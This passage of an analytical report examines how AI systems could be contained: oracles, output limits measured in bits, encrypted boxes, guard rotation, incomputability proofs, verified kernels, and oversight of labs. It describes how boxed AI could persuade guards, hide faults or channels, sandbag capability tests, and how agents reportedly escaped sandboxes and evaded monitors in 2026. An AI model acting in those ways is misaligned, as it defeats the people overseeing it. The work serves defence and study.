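If a system can do harm through its output, operators can restrict that output. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the "oracle", an AI system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

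An oracle has no tools, so it can't run commands, log in to other machines or send messages to strangers. This would have prevented the incidents of 2026, all of which involved agents with tools. A person also decides whether to act on each answer. But an oracle that answers in ordinary text can still try to persuade its readers, and one that writes code can still hide a fault in it. An oracle also lacks most of what makes agents valuable, since a person has to carry out every step.

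Operators could also erase the oracle's memory after each question. That would make it harder for the oracle to win a guard's trust over several weeks or spread a plan across many answers. It would also make the oracle worse at long projects, and the safeguard would fail if people pasted earlier answers into later questions.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest another restriction, keeping answers short and slow. In their experiment, a limit of about 50 words and a delay of about 90 seconds reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached debate champion, and users would lose the long, detailed answers that many of them want. The delay could even help a more capable system. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that an AI can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, and a 90-second delay would give it more time to do this. To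 prevent that, operators would have to suspend the computation during the delay as well as hold back the message.

Multiple-choice answers, the strictest of Babcock's output policies, go much further. Suppose the operators set a test of ten questions with four options each. The number of ways to fill in the answer sheet is

4¹⁰ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576,

so one sheet can carry at most 20 bits. It carries fewer if the system has to answer correctly, because then it has less freedom to encode anything else.

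The limit holds only if no other information gets out. If the system may leave questions blank, each question has five possible outcomes and the maximum rises to about 23 bits. If the sheet may arrive at any time within about 17 minutes and the operators can see the second at which it arrives, the timing adds another 10 bits. The operators should therefore release every sheet at a fixed time and treat a blank as one of the four options.

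| What the system might try to send | Size in bits | Ten-question tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any four letters | about 19 | 1 |
| A random password of eight lower-case letters | about 38 | 2 |
| The picture message that astronomers sent into space from Arecibo in 1974 | 1,679 | 84 |
| A one-kilobyte message | 8,000 | 400 |
| The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each | 8 trillion | 400 billion |

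Twenty bits of multiple-choice answers are far too few to hold an argument for release or a useful program. To send anything longer, the system would need many tests and an accomplice who collected the answer sheets and knew the code. Limiting the system to multiple-choice answers therefore blocks smuggling better than a rate limit on the network, which lets short messages through.

The limit does much less to make an answer safe to act on. Suppose one question asks which of four experimental drugs a hospital should give to 10,000 patients. The answer contains only two bits, but if one of the drugs is lethal, that is enough to choose it. The system doesn't have to get anything out, because the operators have already listed the drug and their own staff will administer it. The possible harm depends on the worst option on the list. If the ten answers guide ten connected decisions, it depends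 on the worst of about a million combinations.

Operators can make such a test safe by offering only options they would accept even if an enemy made the choice. If all four drugs have already passed safety trials, the worst outcome is that patients get the least effective one. But drawing up the list takes much of the expertise the system was supposed to provide. The system also can't propose a fifth drug, though proposing new drugs may have been the main reason to build it.

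### Answers that a computer can check

For some questions, operators can get a reliable answer from a system they don't trust. They ask it for a mathematical proof, and a small, well-tested program checks every step. If nobody reads the proof and the checker outputs only whether it is valid, the operators receive a single bit. They can rely on this bit, unlike the choice of drug, because the system can't make a sound checker accept an invalid proof.

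Requiring a proof blocks false answers, including false claims that a piece of code does what its users asked for. But the proved statement may leave out something they wanted. A program proved to sort every list correctly could still send a copy of the list to somebody else. The operators would have to think of that danger and rule it out in the statement to be proved. The method also works only for questions with an exact formal statement, which excludes most questions in medicine, business and politics.

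There is a second gap if people see the answer itself. If a problem has 1,024 correct solutions, a system can send 10 bits through its choice of solution, or can pick the one that suits it. Paul Christiano recognised this in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) and considered problems with a unique answer the cleanest case.

Christiano's post describes the most thorough box that anyone has proposed. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without being able to read it. The computer adds, compares and moves scrambled numbers, and the result comes out scrambled too. Only the holder of a secret key can read it. Craig Gentry had recently shown that such a scheme exists, provided that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as it seems. In Christiano's box:

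1. The operators encrypt the AI system's program and keep the secret key well away from it.
2. A computer runs the encrypted program, which writes its answer in encrypted form.
3. The operators destroy the system.
4. An automatic test examines the answer, still in encrypted form, and the operators decrypt one bit: pass or fail.
5. They decrypt the answer only if it passes.

In his main example, the answer is the code for a new AI system that the test can certify as safe. The operators then run the new system in encrypted form too and decrypt only its output.

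The box protects against the leaks that physical shielding tries to stop. The running computer still gives off heat and radio signals, but these carry no usable information about what the system is doing. If they did, an observer could use them to tell the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. The machine that handles the secret key is an exception, because its signals might reveal the key. Christiano suggested using a quantum computer for that machine.

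The main weakness, as he acknowledged, is that somebody has to write an automatic test that leaves the system no room to do harm. The encryption guarantees that nothing comes out except through the test, but it doesn't guarantee that the test is good. One commenter thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify the safety of a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. Another replied that the superintelligence could write the proof, and that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. This is a good reply if people can define "safe" precisely enough to prove that a system meets the definition, which the second commenter acknowledged might be as hard as the original problem.

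*FHE can't save us*, a LessWrong post, estimates that fully homomorphic encryption slows a computation down by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. An answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 12 days. These figures are rough and may be too low, because the post also gives nine seconds for multiplying two encrypted numbers. An ordinary chip does this in nanoseconds, which implies a factor in the billions. In a highly optimistic scenario with several breakthroughs, the post estimates a factor of 10 to 100, but says that any developer under competitive pressure would be unlikely to accept even that.

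A commenter on the post prefers secure multi-party computation, which divides the work among several parties so that none of them sees the whole, and claims that it is orders of magnitude faster. This method depends on the parties not pooling what they have, so it again relies on people, who could be persuaded to share their parts.

### Better guards and better checks

Yudkowsky's gatekeeper is alone, may not consult anyone and can release the AI. A sensible organisation would not guard a dangerous machine that way. It could train its guards, require two of them to approve a release, rotate them, and have other people check the output before anyone uses it.

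Pairing guards could help a great deal. Suppose each guard would give in during one shift out of 100. If one guard can open the box alone, the chance that it opens within 50 shifts is about 39%. If two guards must agree, and each gives in independently of the other, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But an argument that persuades one guard may well persuade a colleague with the same training and outlook. The second guard would then add as little protection as a second software layer with the same flaw as the first.

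Rotating the guards stops a guard from becoming attached to the system and limits what the system can learn about each one. It also gives the system more people to try to influence. *Artificial Influence* notes that an AI does not tire and can adjust its approach using everything it has learned from earlier conversations, so operators should also erase its memory between shifts.

A stronger measure is to ensure that nobody who reads the system's answers has the power to release it. The system would then have to persuade its readers to persuade the people who can release it. Yudkowsky points out that if security were lax enough, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, so the rule has to cover everyone who can get near the machine. With this separation, the risk of release looks manageable for systems about as persuasive as today's. Neither the box games nor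 the 2026 study can show whether the separation would work against a far more persuasive system.

The same measures do much less against a system that persuades people to act for it. A reader without a key can still spend money, hire staff and vote. A laboratory can train and supervise a few dozen readers, but no company can pair or rotate the hundreds of millions of people who talk to chatbots every week. Labelling messages as AI-generated may not help either, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that such labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive.

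Checking works best against hidden faults, because reviewers can test a program or design before anyone relies on it. If they catch nine out of ten deliberate faults, a plan that needs three faults to get through has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding. One proven attempt would also give the operators a strong reason to shut the system down, although they may find it hard to tell a deliberate fault from an honest mistake. A plan that needs only one fault succeeds one time in ten, which is far too often if the design is for a reactor or the next AI system.

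Commenters under Christiano's post discussed a particularly hard case, in which a boxed system writes a textbook on how to build a safe AI. One suggested that each generation of researchers write a new textbook for the next, so that any manipulation in the original would break down along the way. Another replied that a text able to take over its reader's mind could make that reader write another one like it. A third doubted that words on a page, read at normal speed, could take over anyone's mind, but accepted that nobody could trust the methods in the book. Even without mind control, a careful reader can miss an error that a much better expert has deliberately hidden.

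Review also uses up time the system was meant to save. If engineers need four weeks to check a design they could have drawn themselves in six, the system has saved them two weeks, and a manager who wants to save more has to cut the checking.

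## Is containing a superintelligent system possible in principle?

Engineers can repair many of the weaknesses described so far, but some writers believe that no amount of repair would be enough to contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. Others reserve the term for a system that outperforms whole organisations of people. Nobody has tried to contain either kind, so the debate rests on theoretical arguments.

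Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "impossible" can refer to a mathematical proof from stated assumptions or just mean "I can't see any way to do that". One working design would refute the second kind of claim. It would not refute a correct proof, but it might show that the proof's assumptions don't describe the machine in question.

### Three arguments against confinement

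Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, called confinement intrinsically impractical in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asked readers to imagine that masters who think a million times more slowly than they do have locked them in a house with only limited data access to the outside. He thought such prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free within a few years, as the prisoners experience time. An hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoners.

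Vinge's prisoner thinks faster than the masters but isn't otherwise cleverer, so the argument doesn't depend on a superior mind. It assumes that the masters leave the machine running while they deliberate, and then take its advice. Operators could suspend the computation between messages and allow only as much thinking time as a task requires. Extra time also doesn't supply missing facts. A prisoner who has never seen the lock can't deduce its combination in 114 years, but might learn a good deal about the people who know the combination.

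In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered creating AI systems inside a simulated world, where developers would watch how they behave and let them out only if they seemed benign. A perfectly leakproof simulation would let no information in or out. Chalmers judged this impossible or at least pointless, because watching the simulation already lets information out, and a simulation that nobody watches is useless.

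This argument is convincing, but it rules out only containment with zero leakage. Lampson rejected total isolation in 1973 for much the same reason and worked on limiting leaks instead. A more difficult problem for the simulated world is that a system that suspects it is being watched may behave well until it is released.

Yampolskiy, who helped write the requirements for a container in 2016, defends the broadest of the three claims. He points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has shown this for the control of highly capable AI. He then considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because developers will eventually have to face it and may get only one chance. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that anything less than complete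 safety is not enough when human existence is at stake. In his view, methods that limit what a system can do are temporary at best.

Security researchers routinely plan for the worst case, so it is reasonable for Yampolskiy to study it. But a negative answer for the worst case does not show whether easier cases are controllable, as he recognises. He calls a program that plays tic-tac-toe fully controllable and leaves the cases in between for later work.

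Yampolskiy's standard of complete safety is harder to defend. If containment has a fixed 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is 63%. At 0.1% a year it is about 10%, and at one in a million it is 0.01%. Yampolskiy is right that a small risk adds up over a long enough time. But lowering the yearly risk also greatly lowers the long-term risk, so partial safety is worth a great deal even if certainty is impossible.

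### The incomputability theorem

None of these arguments is a proof. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues offered one in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which appeared in a journal in 2021. They generously assume that people can write, in a precise programming language, perfectly reliable rules for preventing harm, and then ask whether a computer could apply them.

Their proof relies on a result from the 1930s. Some programs finish, or "halt", and others run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure can tell which will happen for every program and every input. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. Computer scientists call this question, the halting problem, "undecidable", which means that no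 algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer to every case in a finite time.

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They define two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE if it won't.
- Control(R, D) stops R from running on D if Harm(R, D) is TRUE and lets it run otherwise.

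Harm must always finish and always be right. It also has to work in isolation, because a test that harmed people would defeat its own purpose. The proof turns any such function into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Assume that Harm exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two instructions. The first runs T on I. The second calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
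3. T by itself harms nobody, because it has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people only if it reaches its second instruction, which happens exactly when T halts on I.
4. Ask for Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)). TRUE means that T halts on I, and FALSE means that it runs forever.
5. T and I could be anything, so this procedure solves the halting problem. Turing and Church proved that nothing can. Harm therefore does not exist.

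In one line,

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE ⇔ HaltHarm(T, I) harms humans ⇔ T halts on I.

The theorem concerns arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program a computer can run, that it can receive equally varied inputs, and that it has at least one way to harm people. Under these assumptions, nobody can compute Harm for the machine. Control depends on Harm, so the paper's corollary is that the containment problem is "incomputable".

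The proof doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent. An ordinary laptop that can run any program and open a dam's floodgates meets all the assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but this doubt comes from their view of what such a machine might do, not from the theorem.

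### What a cautious checker can do

The checker in the theorem must always answer, never approve a harmful program, and never refuse a harmless one. Any two of these requirements are easy to satisfy together.

| What the checker does | Always answers | Never approves a harmful program | Never refuses a harmless program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approves everything | Yes | No | Yes |
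| Simulates the program in isolation, then refuses it if harm occurs and approves it if it ends harmlessly | No, because some programs never end | Yes | Yes |

A practical checker can relax the third demand. It approves only the programs it can prove safe and refuses the rest, including some that would have done no harm.

A program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and open the floodgates of a dam if it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists and still don't know. Nobody can therefore say whether the program would ever open the gates, so a checker that approves only programs known to be safe must reject it.

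Now suppose the computer cuts the program off after a billion steps. The program can then test at most a billion even numbers, the largest about two billion. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so the gates will stay shut. A checker without this result can still get the answer by running the program for a billion steps with the floodgates disconnected. The same method works for any program with a fixed limit on its steps and a known input, as long as the checker can recognise harm when it occurs.

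The checker may refuse programs that are harmless. Most mathematicians expect that no exception exists, in which case the unlimited program is one of these. Checking by simulation takes about as long as running the program, so it roughly doubles the computation needed. It also gets much harder when the program talks to people. If a person could respond to each message in any of 1,000 ways, ten exchanges could unfold in 10³⁰ ways, and the checker would have to cover them all to guarantee safety. The operators might have to stop the system after a single answer.

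Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this response and reject it. They accept that checkers can handle highly restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling. But they argue that to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, a superintelligence needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They may be right, but this is a judgment about usefulness, and they don't prove it. A system that only designed vaccine candidates from a fixed database might still be useful.

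Real computers have finite memory, unlike Turing's imaginary machine, so a checker could in principle find out what a program will do by waiting. A closed computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state, and a deterministic program that repeats a state will loop forever. But one kilobyte of memory already allows about 10²⁴⁰⁸ states, so the theorem's conclusion still holds in practice if the checker has no better method than waiting.

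Better methods sometimes exist, as the paper's own example has since shown. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts. Whether an arbitrary program is a busy beaver is undecidable. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues could report only a record-holder among programs with five internal states, which halted after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 unusual programs that nobody had managed to classify. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that the record-holder was the winner. The collaboration has had much less success with six states, far fewer than a superintelligence would have, because some six-state programs raise questions that seem far beyond current mathematics.

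The theorem's most important limitation is that it concerns prediction, and operators can also limit a program without predicting what it will do. A machine whose only output is answers to ten four-option multiple-choice questions sends out at most 20 bits, whatever program it runs, and a machine without electricity sends out nothing. These measures also restrict harmless behaviour, so they aren't containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, which requires a control strategy to allow every harmless action. An operator who wants to keep a system's effects below some limit, and is willing to lose some of its usefulness, can still count them as containment.

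### What formal verification can establish

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise description of what it should do. It works on programs that engineers have written with a proof in mind. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, its developers completed the first main proof, which showed that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what the specification requires. Later proofs showed that the kernel prevents programs from reading or changing each other's memory without permission.

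This matters for sandboxes, which are only as secure as the kernel beneath them. If seL4's proofs and their assumptions hold, an agent won't find flaws in its code like the hundreds that OpenAI's agents found in Linux, however long it searches. In a test for DARPA, the American defence research agency, hackers were given access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's software and failed to break into the rest in six weeks.

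Verification takes a lot of work, however. The first proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. At the same effort per line, verifying 30 million lines would take about 70,000 person-years, and the effort would probably grow faster than the number of lines. AI systems that write proofs may greatly reduce this effort.

Proofs that took less work would still cover only what the engineers put into their mathematical model. The seL4 proofs assume that the processor and memory work as their designers intended. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can flip bits in memory it has no permission to touch by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. This technique, called Rowhammer, exploits the electrical behaviour of memory chips, which a proof about the kernel's code does not describe. The timing channel that OpenAI's agents used between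 virtual machines also lies outside the main proofs. A verified kernel also enforces whatever permissions people give it, so if an engineer lets a program use a misconfigured DNS service, as happened at OpenAI in September, the kernel will allow it.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that humans specify requirements and machines prove that powerful AI systems themselves, and the hardware they run on, meet them. A chip, for example, could run only programs that come with a proof that they obey certain rules. People wouldn't have to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it, because a small program could check it.

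Modern AI models are poor candidates for such proofs, because nobody wrote their billions of parameters to a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using the model to learn a skill, then extracting that skill into ordinary code whose properties a machine can prove. They expect AI to make this practical soon. Engineers have extracted code from some small networks, but it is far from clear that anyone could do the same for a system that writes software or runs a laboratory.

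Defining harm is a deeper difficulty. An engineer could prove that a machine that makes DNA to order never produces a sequence on a list of known pathogens. But proving that it never produces anything dangerous to people would require a mathematical model of the human body and of everything anyone might do with the product. Alfonseca and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that people could write perfect rules. In practice it may be a bigger obstacle than the halting problem, because people can easily mistake a proof that a machine obeys an incomplete rule for a proof that it is safe.

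### Building security on limits that bind any mind

Theorems about what computers can't do also apply to a superintelligence. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so a superintelligent computer can't solve it either, and can't always predict what another program will do. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) presents results on the difficulty of preventing users from extracting unwanted information from an AI system with prompts, and applies them to superintelligence. It also presents limits on which scientific truths an AI system can prove, similar to the limits on humans.

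Researchers at RAND have tried to use such limits for defence. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon looked for fundamental limits that no intelligence could overcome. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise a RAND report that builds on this work. They hope to use limits from computational complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world as the basic components of secure systems. They present this as a hypothesis and do not promise perfect containment. They aim to make an attack slower, more resource-intensive and easier to notice.

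In one illustration, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message while an AI adversary called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan begins by looking for stored keys, so Alice and Bob move the keys offline. As he becomes more capable, they add shielding against stray signals and switch to ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. In the end AIvan can discover new physics, and Alice and Bob fall back on a one-time pad.

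A one-time pad is a secret string of random bits as long as the message. Alice adds it to her message bit by bit, without carrying, and Bob reverses the operation. For an intercepted text c and any possible message m of the same length, exactly one pad k turns m into c:

k = m ⊕ c.

All pads were equally likely, so the intercepted text fits every message equally well, and P(m | c) = P(m). If the message is a random password of eight lower-case letters, AIvan faces about 209 billion possibilities both before and after he intercepts the text. Intelligence doesn't help him, because the text contains no clue to the message. This holds only if the pad is truly random, Alice and Bob never reuse it, and they share it in advance without AIvan getting a copy.

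Ordinary ciphers use shorter keys and rely on the work needed to guess them. A 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible values. The laws of physics require at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules to erase one bit of information at the temperature of deep space. If testing each key meant erasing just one bit, testing them all would take 3.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, which is as much energy as the Sun emits in 280 billion billion years.

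This limit applies only to an attacker who tries the keys one by one on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer could in theory find the key in about 2¹²⁸ steps, roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. An attacker might also find a flaw in the cipher. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no such flaw, whereas the one-time pad's limit is a theorem.

Two essays question more generally whether complexity theory limits AI in practice. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that results about hard problems mostly concern methods that must solve every case exactly, and concludes that they put no practical bound on AI. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a slight advantage in intelligence may have disproportionate effects, and that a system can obtain more computing power. A machine doesn't need a perfect plan if a fairly good one lets it escape. The incomputability theorem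 faces a similar objection, since worst-case results don't show that a cautious checker or a resourceful attacker is bound to fail.

Chaos also limits what a superintelligent system can do. *The Power of Intelligence* explains that some systems magnify uncertainty exponentially, which puts a low ceiling on how well even an arbitrarily intelligent system can do certain tasks. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise extend it by about 40. A boxed system therefore can't work out from first principles everything that will happen after it sends a message. But an agent that can watch events and adjust needs to predict much less, just as a sailor can reach port without a perfect forecast. Operators therefore have a reason to restrict what a system learns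 about the results of its answers, even when they have to let the answers out.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater think a system could get around all these limits by persuading people, but not reliably, because persuasion can fail and each failed attempt risks exposing the system. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action, or dividing a secret among them so that no one person holds it. Suppose five of nine keyholders must agree, and a system has an independent 10% chance of persuading each one. Its chance of persuading at least five is about 0.09%. If its chance with each keyholder is 90%, its chance of persuading at least five rises to 99.9%. Requiring five of nine is therefore safer than relying on one keyholder only if each is more likely to refuse than agree.

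### Can a whole society use such defences?

The RAND proposal also shifts the defences from a box around the machine, the subject of most of the earlier arguments, to the infrastructure and computer networks that a hostile system might attack. Critics see a major advantage in this because it would work where a box at the developer's laboratory does nothing, against a model that is stolen, has weights anyone can download, or has an owner who wants to do harm.

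Critics doubt that a superintelligent system can be contained, because many of the recommended safeguards have already failed against people. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, got into an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that was protected by an air gap. An insider can open a shielded room, and a narrow connection can carry a short but damaging message. A safeguard that human attackers have beaten can't be relied on to stop a superintelligence.

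A hostile system would also have many possible targets, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, water supplies, food, power stations and self-driving cars. If 1,000 important sites each had an independent 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them would withstand it is only 37%. A system that invented a new kind of weapon could do harm without attacking any of these targets.

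The RAND approach may also be too slow. It calls for engineers to assess their defences repeatedly, which may take years, and AI capabilities could grow faster than engineers can complete these assessments. Governments would also have to pay for protection against a danger many of them doubt is real. Some people conclude that only another superintelligent system could stop a superintelligent one. If so, the owners of the defending system would first have to solve the control problem.

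These are strong objections to protecting everything, but they do not show that limits are useless. Stuxnet crossed an air gap because people carried data into the plant, and stricter handling of that data would have made the attack harder. A country could also protect a few of its most dangerous facilities far better than the rest. RAND still asks, on its page *Planning and Preparedness*, which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

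### Somewhat above and far above human ability

Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify the system's abilities. None of the impossibility arguments shows that people couldn't contain a system somewhat above human level, comparable to a large team of excellent hackers, scientists and negotiators who work quickly and never tire. The operators can ration its thinking time, which weakens Vinge's argument. They can also accept a small, known leak, which is compatible with Chalmers's argument. The incomputability theorem applies to this system no more than to any other program, so a cautious checker could still approve some of its work. A verified kernel and a sound proof checker should both withstand its attacks, and five-of-nine approval could help if the system persuades each keyholder only some of the time. The operators would still make mistakes like those of 2026, but after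 many of them they would probably get a chance to repair the damage and try again.

Purely mathematical limits would still hold for a system far above human level. It couldn't read a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad, fit more than 20 bits of information into a 20-bit message, or get a sound proof checker to accept a false statement. But people could no longer be confident that the mathematics describes the actual machine. An engineer in 1850 who had to seal a room against every possible signal would not have thought to block radio waves, which physicists had yet to discover. A superintelligence might likewise know of channels that people haven't discovered. Tests on weaker systems would reveal little about a superintelligence, and safeguards that depend on a person judging its arguments would not deserve much trust.

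A weaker version of Yampolskiy's conclusion holds, since nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent system, but nobody has proved that containment must fail. The safest way to use such a system would be to request formal proofs, or choices from a list on which every option is acceptable, and to keep it switched off the rest of the time, though few developers would build a superintelligence for such limited use.

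A developer may also not know whether its system is superintelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that people may fail to notice when superintelligent machines arrive, because deciding whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent is undecidable too. They base this on Rice's theorem, under which every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable. As with harm, the result rules out only a test that is right about every program, and developers could still measure many abilities one at a time. A more practical worry is that a system might hide its abilities during those measurements, leaving its operators with safeguards meant for a weaker machine.

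## Which rules and institutions does containment depend on?

A barrier works only if people set it up correctly and notice when it fails. Better software might have closed the internet connection that Anthropic overlooked, or stopped OpenAI's agents after the alert in June, but a person clearly responsible for testing the connection or halting the run might have done the same.

Containment needs people to decide whether a run may start, check that the barrier exists, stop the run if necessary, and answer for any failure. At the leading AI companies, employees do nearly all of the deciding, checking and stopping, and outsiders take part when the company invites them. Public authorities have mostly become involved after a failure.

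### Permission to start a run

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from training to use by employees and another before public release, but nobody outside the company has to approve either step. The American government examines some models before release under a voluntary scheme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified test of hacking ability. Participating developers are asked to give the government up to 30 days with any model above the test's threshold before releasing it to selected partners. By then the developer has finished most of the training and testing in which the 2026 escapes happened. OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a check before release might not have covered it.

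OpenAI's main proposal for the earlier decision is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a run is safe enough to go ahead. Safety cases come from other safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use them for decisions about developing models as well as releasing them.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "no agent in this run can reach the internet", and divides it into smaller claims, for example that the sandbox blocks direct connections and that no service on the network forwards requests to the outside. Each smaller claim is backed by a test result or configuration record, so a reviewer can challenge specific claims and evidence. A reviewer who asked for evidence on every service might have found that nobody had tested the DNS service through which an agent reached a chatbot in September.

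According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines say developers should provide evidence that training has not rewarded bad behaviour, that monitors would catch such behaviour, and that the environment contains the model. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating. They should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and stop training if this passes a set threshold. Records of agents' actions should be stored where nobody can later alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them completely and still have no safety case for letting employees use the model.

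That omission matters because a safety case applies only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Evidence that a model can't leave an offline cluster does little to show that it can't leave an employee's laptop.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger largely because everybody involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. An AI developer that has already booked the computers for a training run has a stronger reason to conclude that its system is safe. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has complained of insufficient care as the company "springs from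 one launch to the next", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

By December 1, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI had proposed common standards for the industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed a set level of ability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this or what role governments would play. It would measure ability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower.

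OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code, so a developer could end up calculating the number used to decide whether it has to prove anything.

### Checking that the barrier exists

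Developers mostly check their own barriers. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, which shows what outsiders can add. The review was small. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher between July 21 and August 11, and they worked under escort on computers that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

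On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assessors' tasks, and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
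| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, still awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; may not publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

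These are useful questions, but none of the four has the stated task of trying to break out of the training environment. So OpenAI's claim that its rebuilt boundary has no easy, hidden route to the internet still hasn't been independently tested. thezvi also points out that nobody is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

The access also appears narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that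 OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Mother Jones has an interest because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement sets out these limits.

OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The terms do handle redactions better than the pilot did. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not demand one merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers of Apollo's reports should at least learn where evidence is missing.

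OpenAI connects the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on September 29. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that chose a friendly auditor or dismissed a critical one might go against its intent but would face no legal penalty under it.

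### Authority to stop a run

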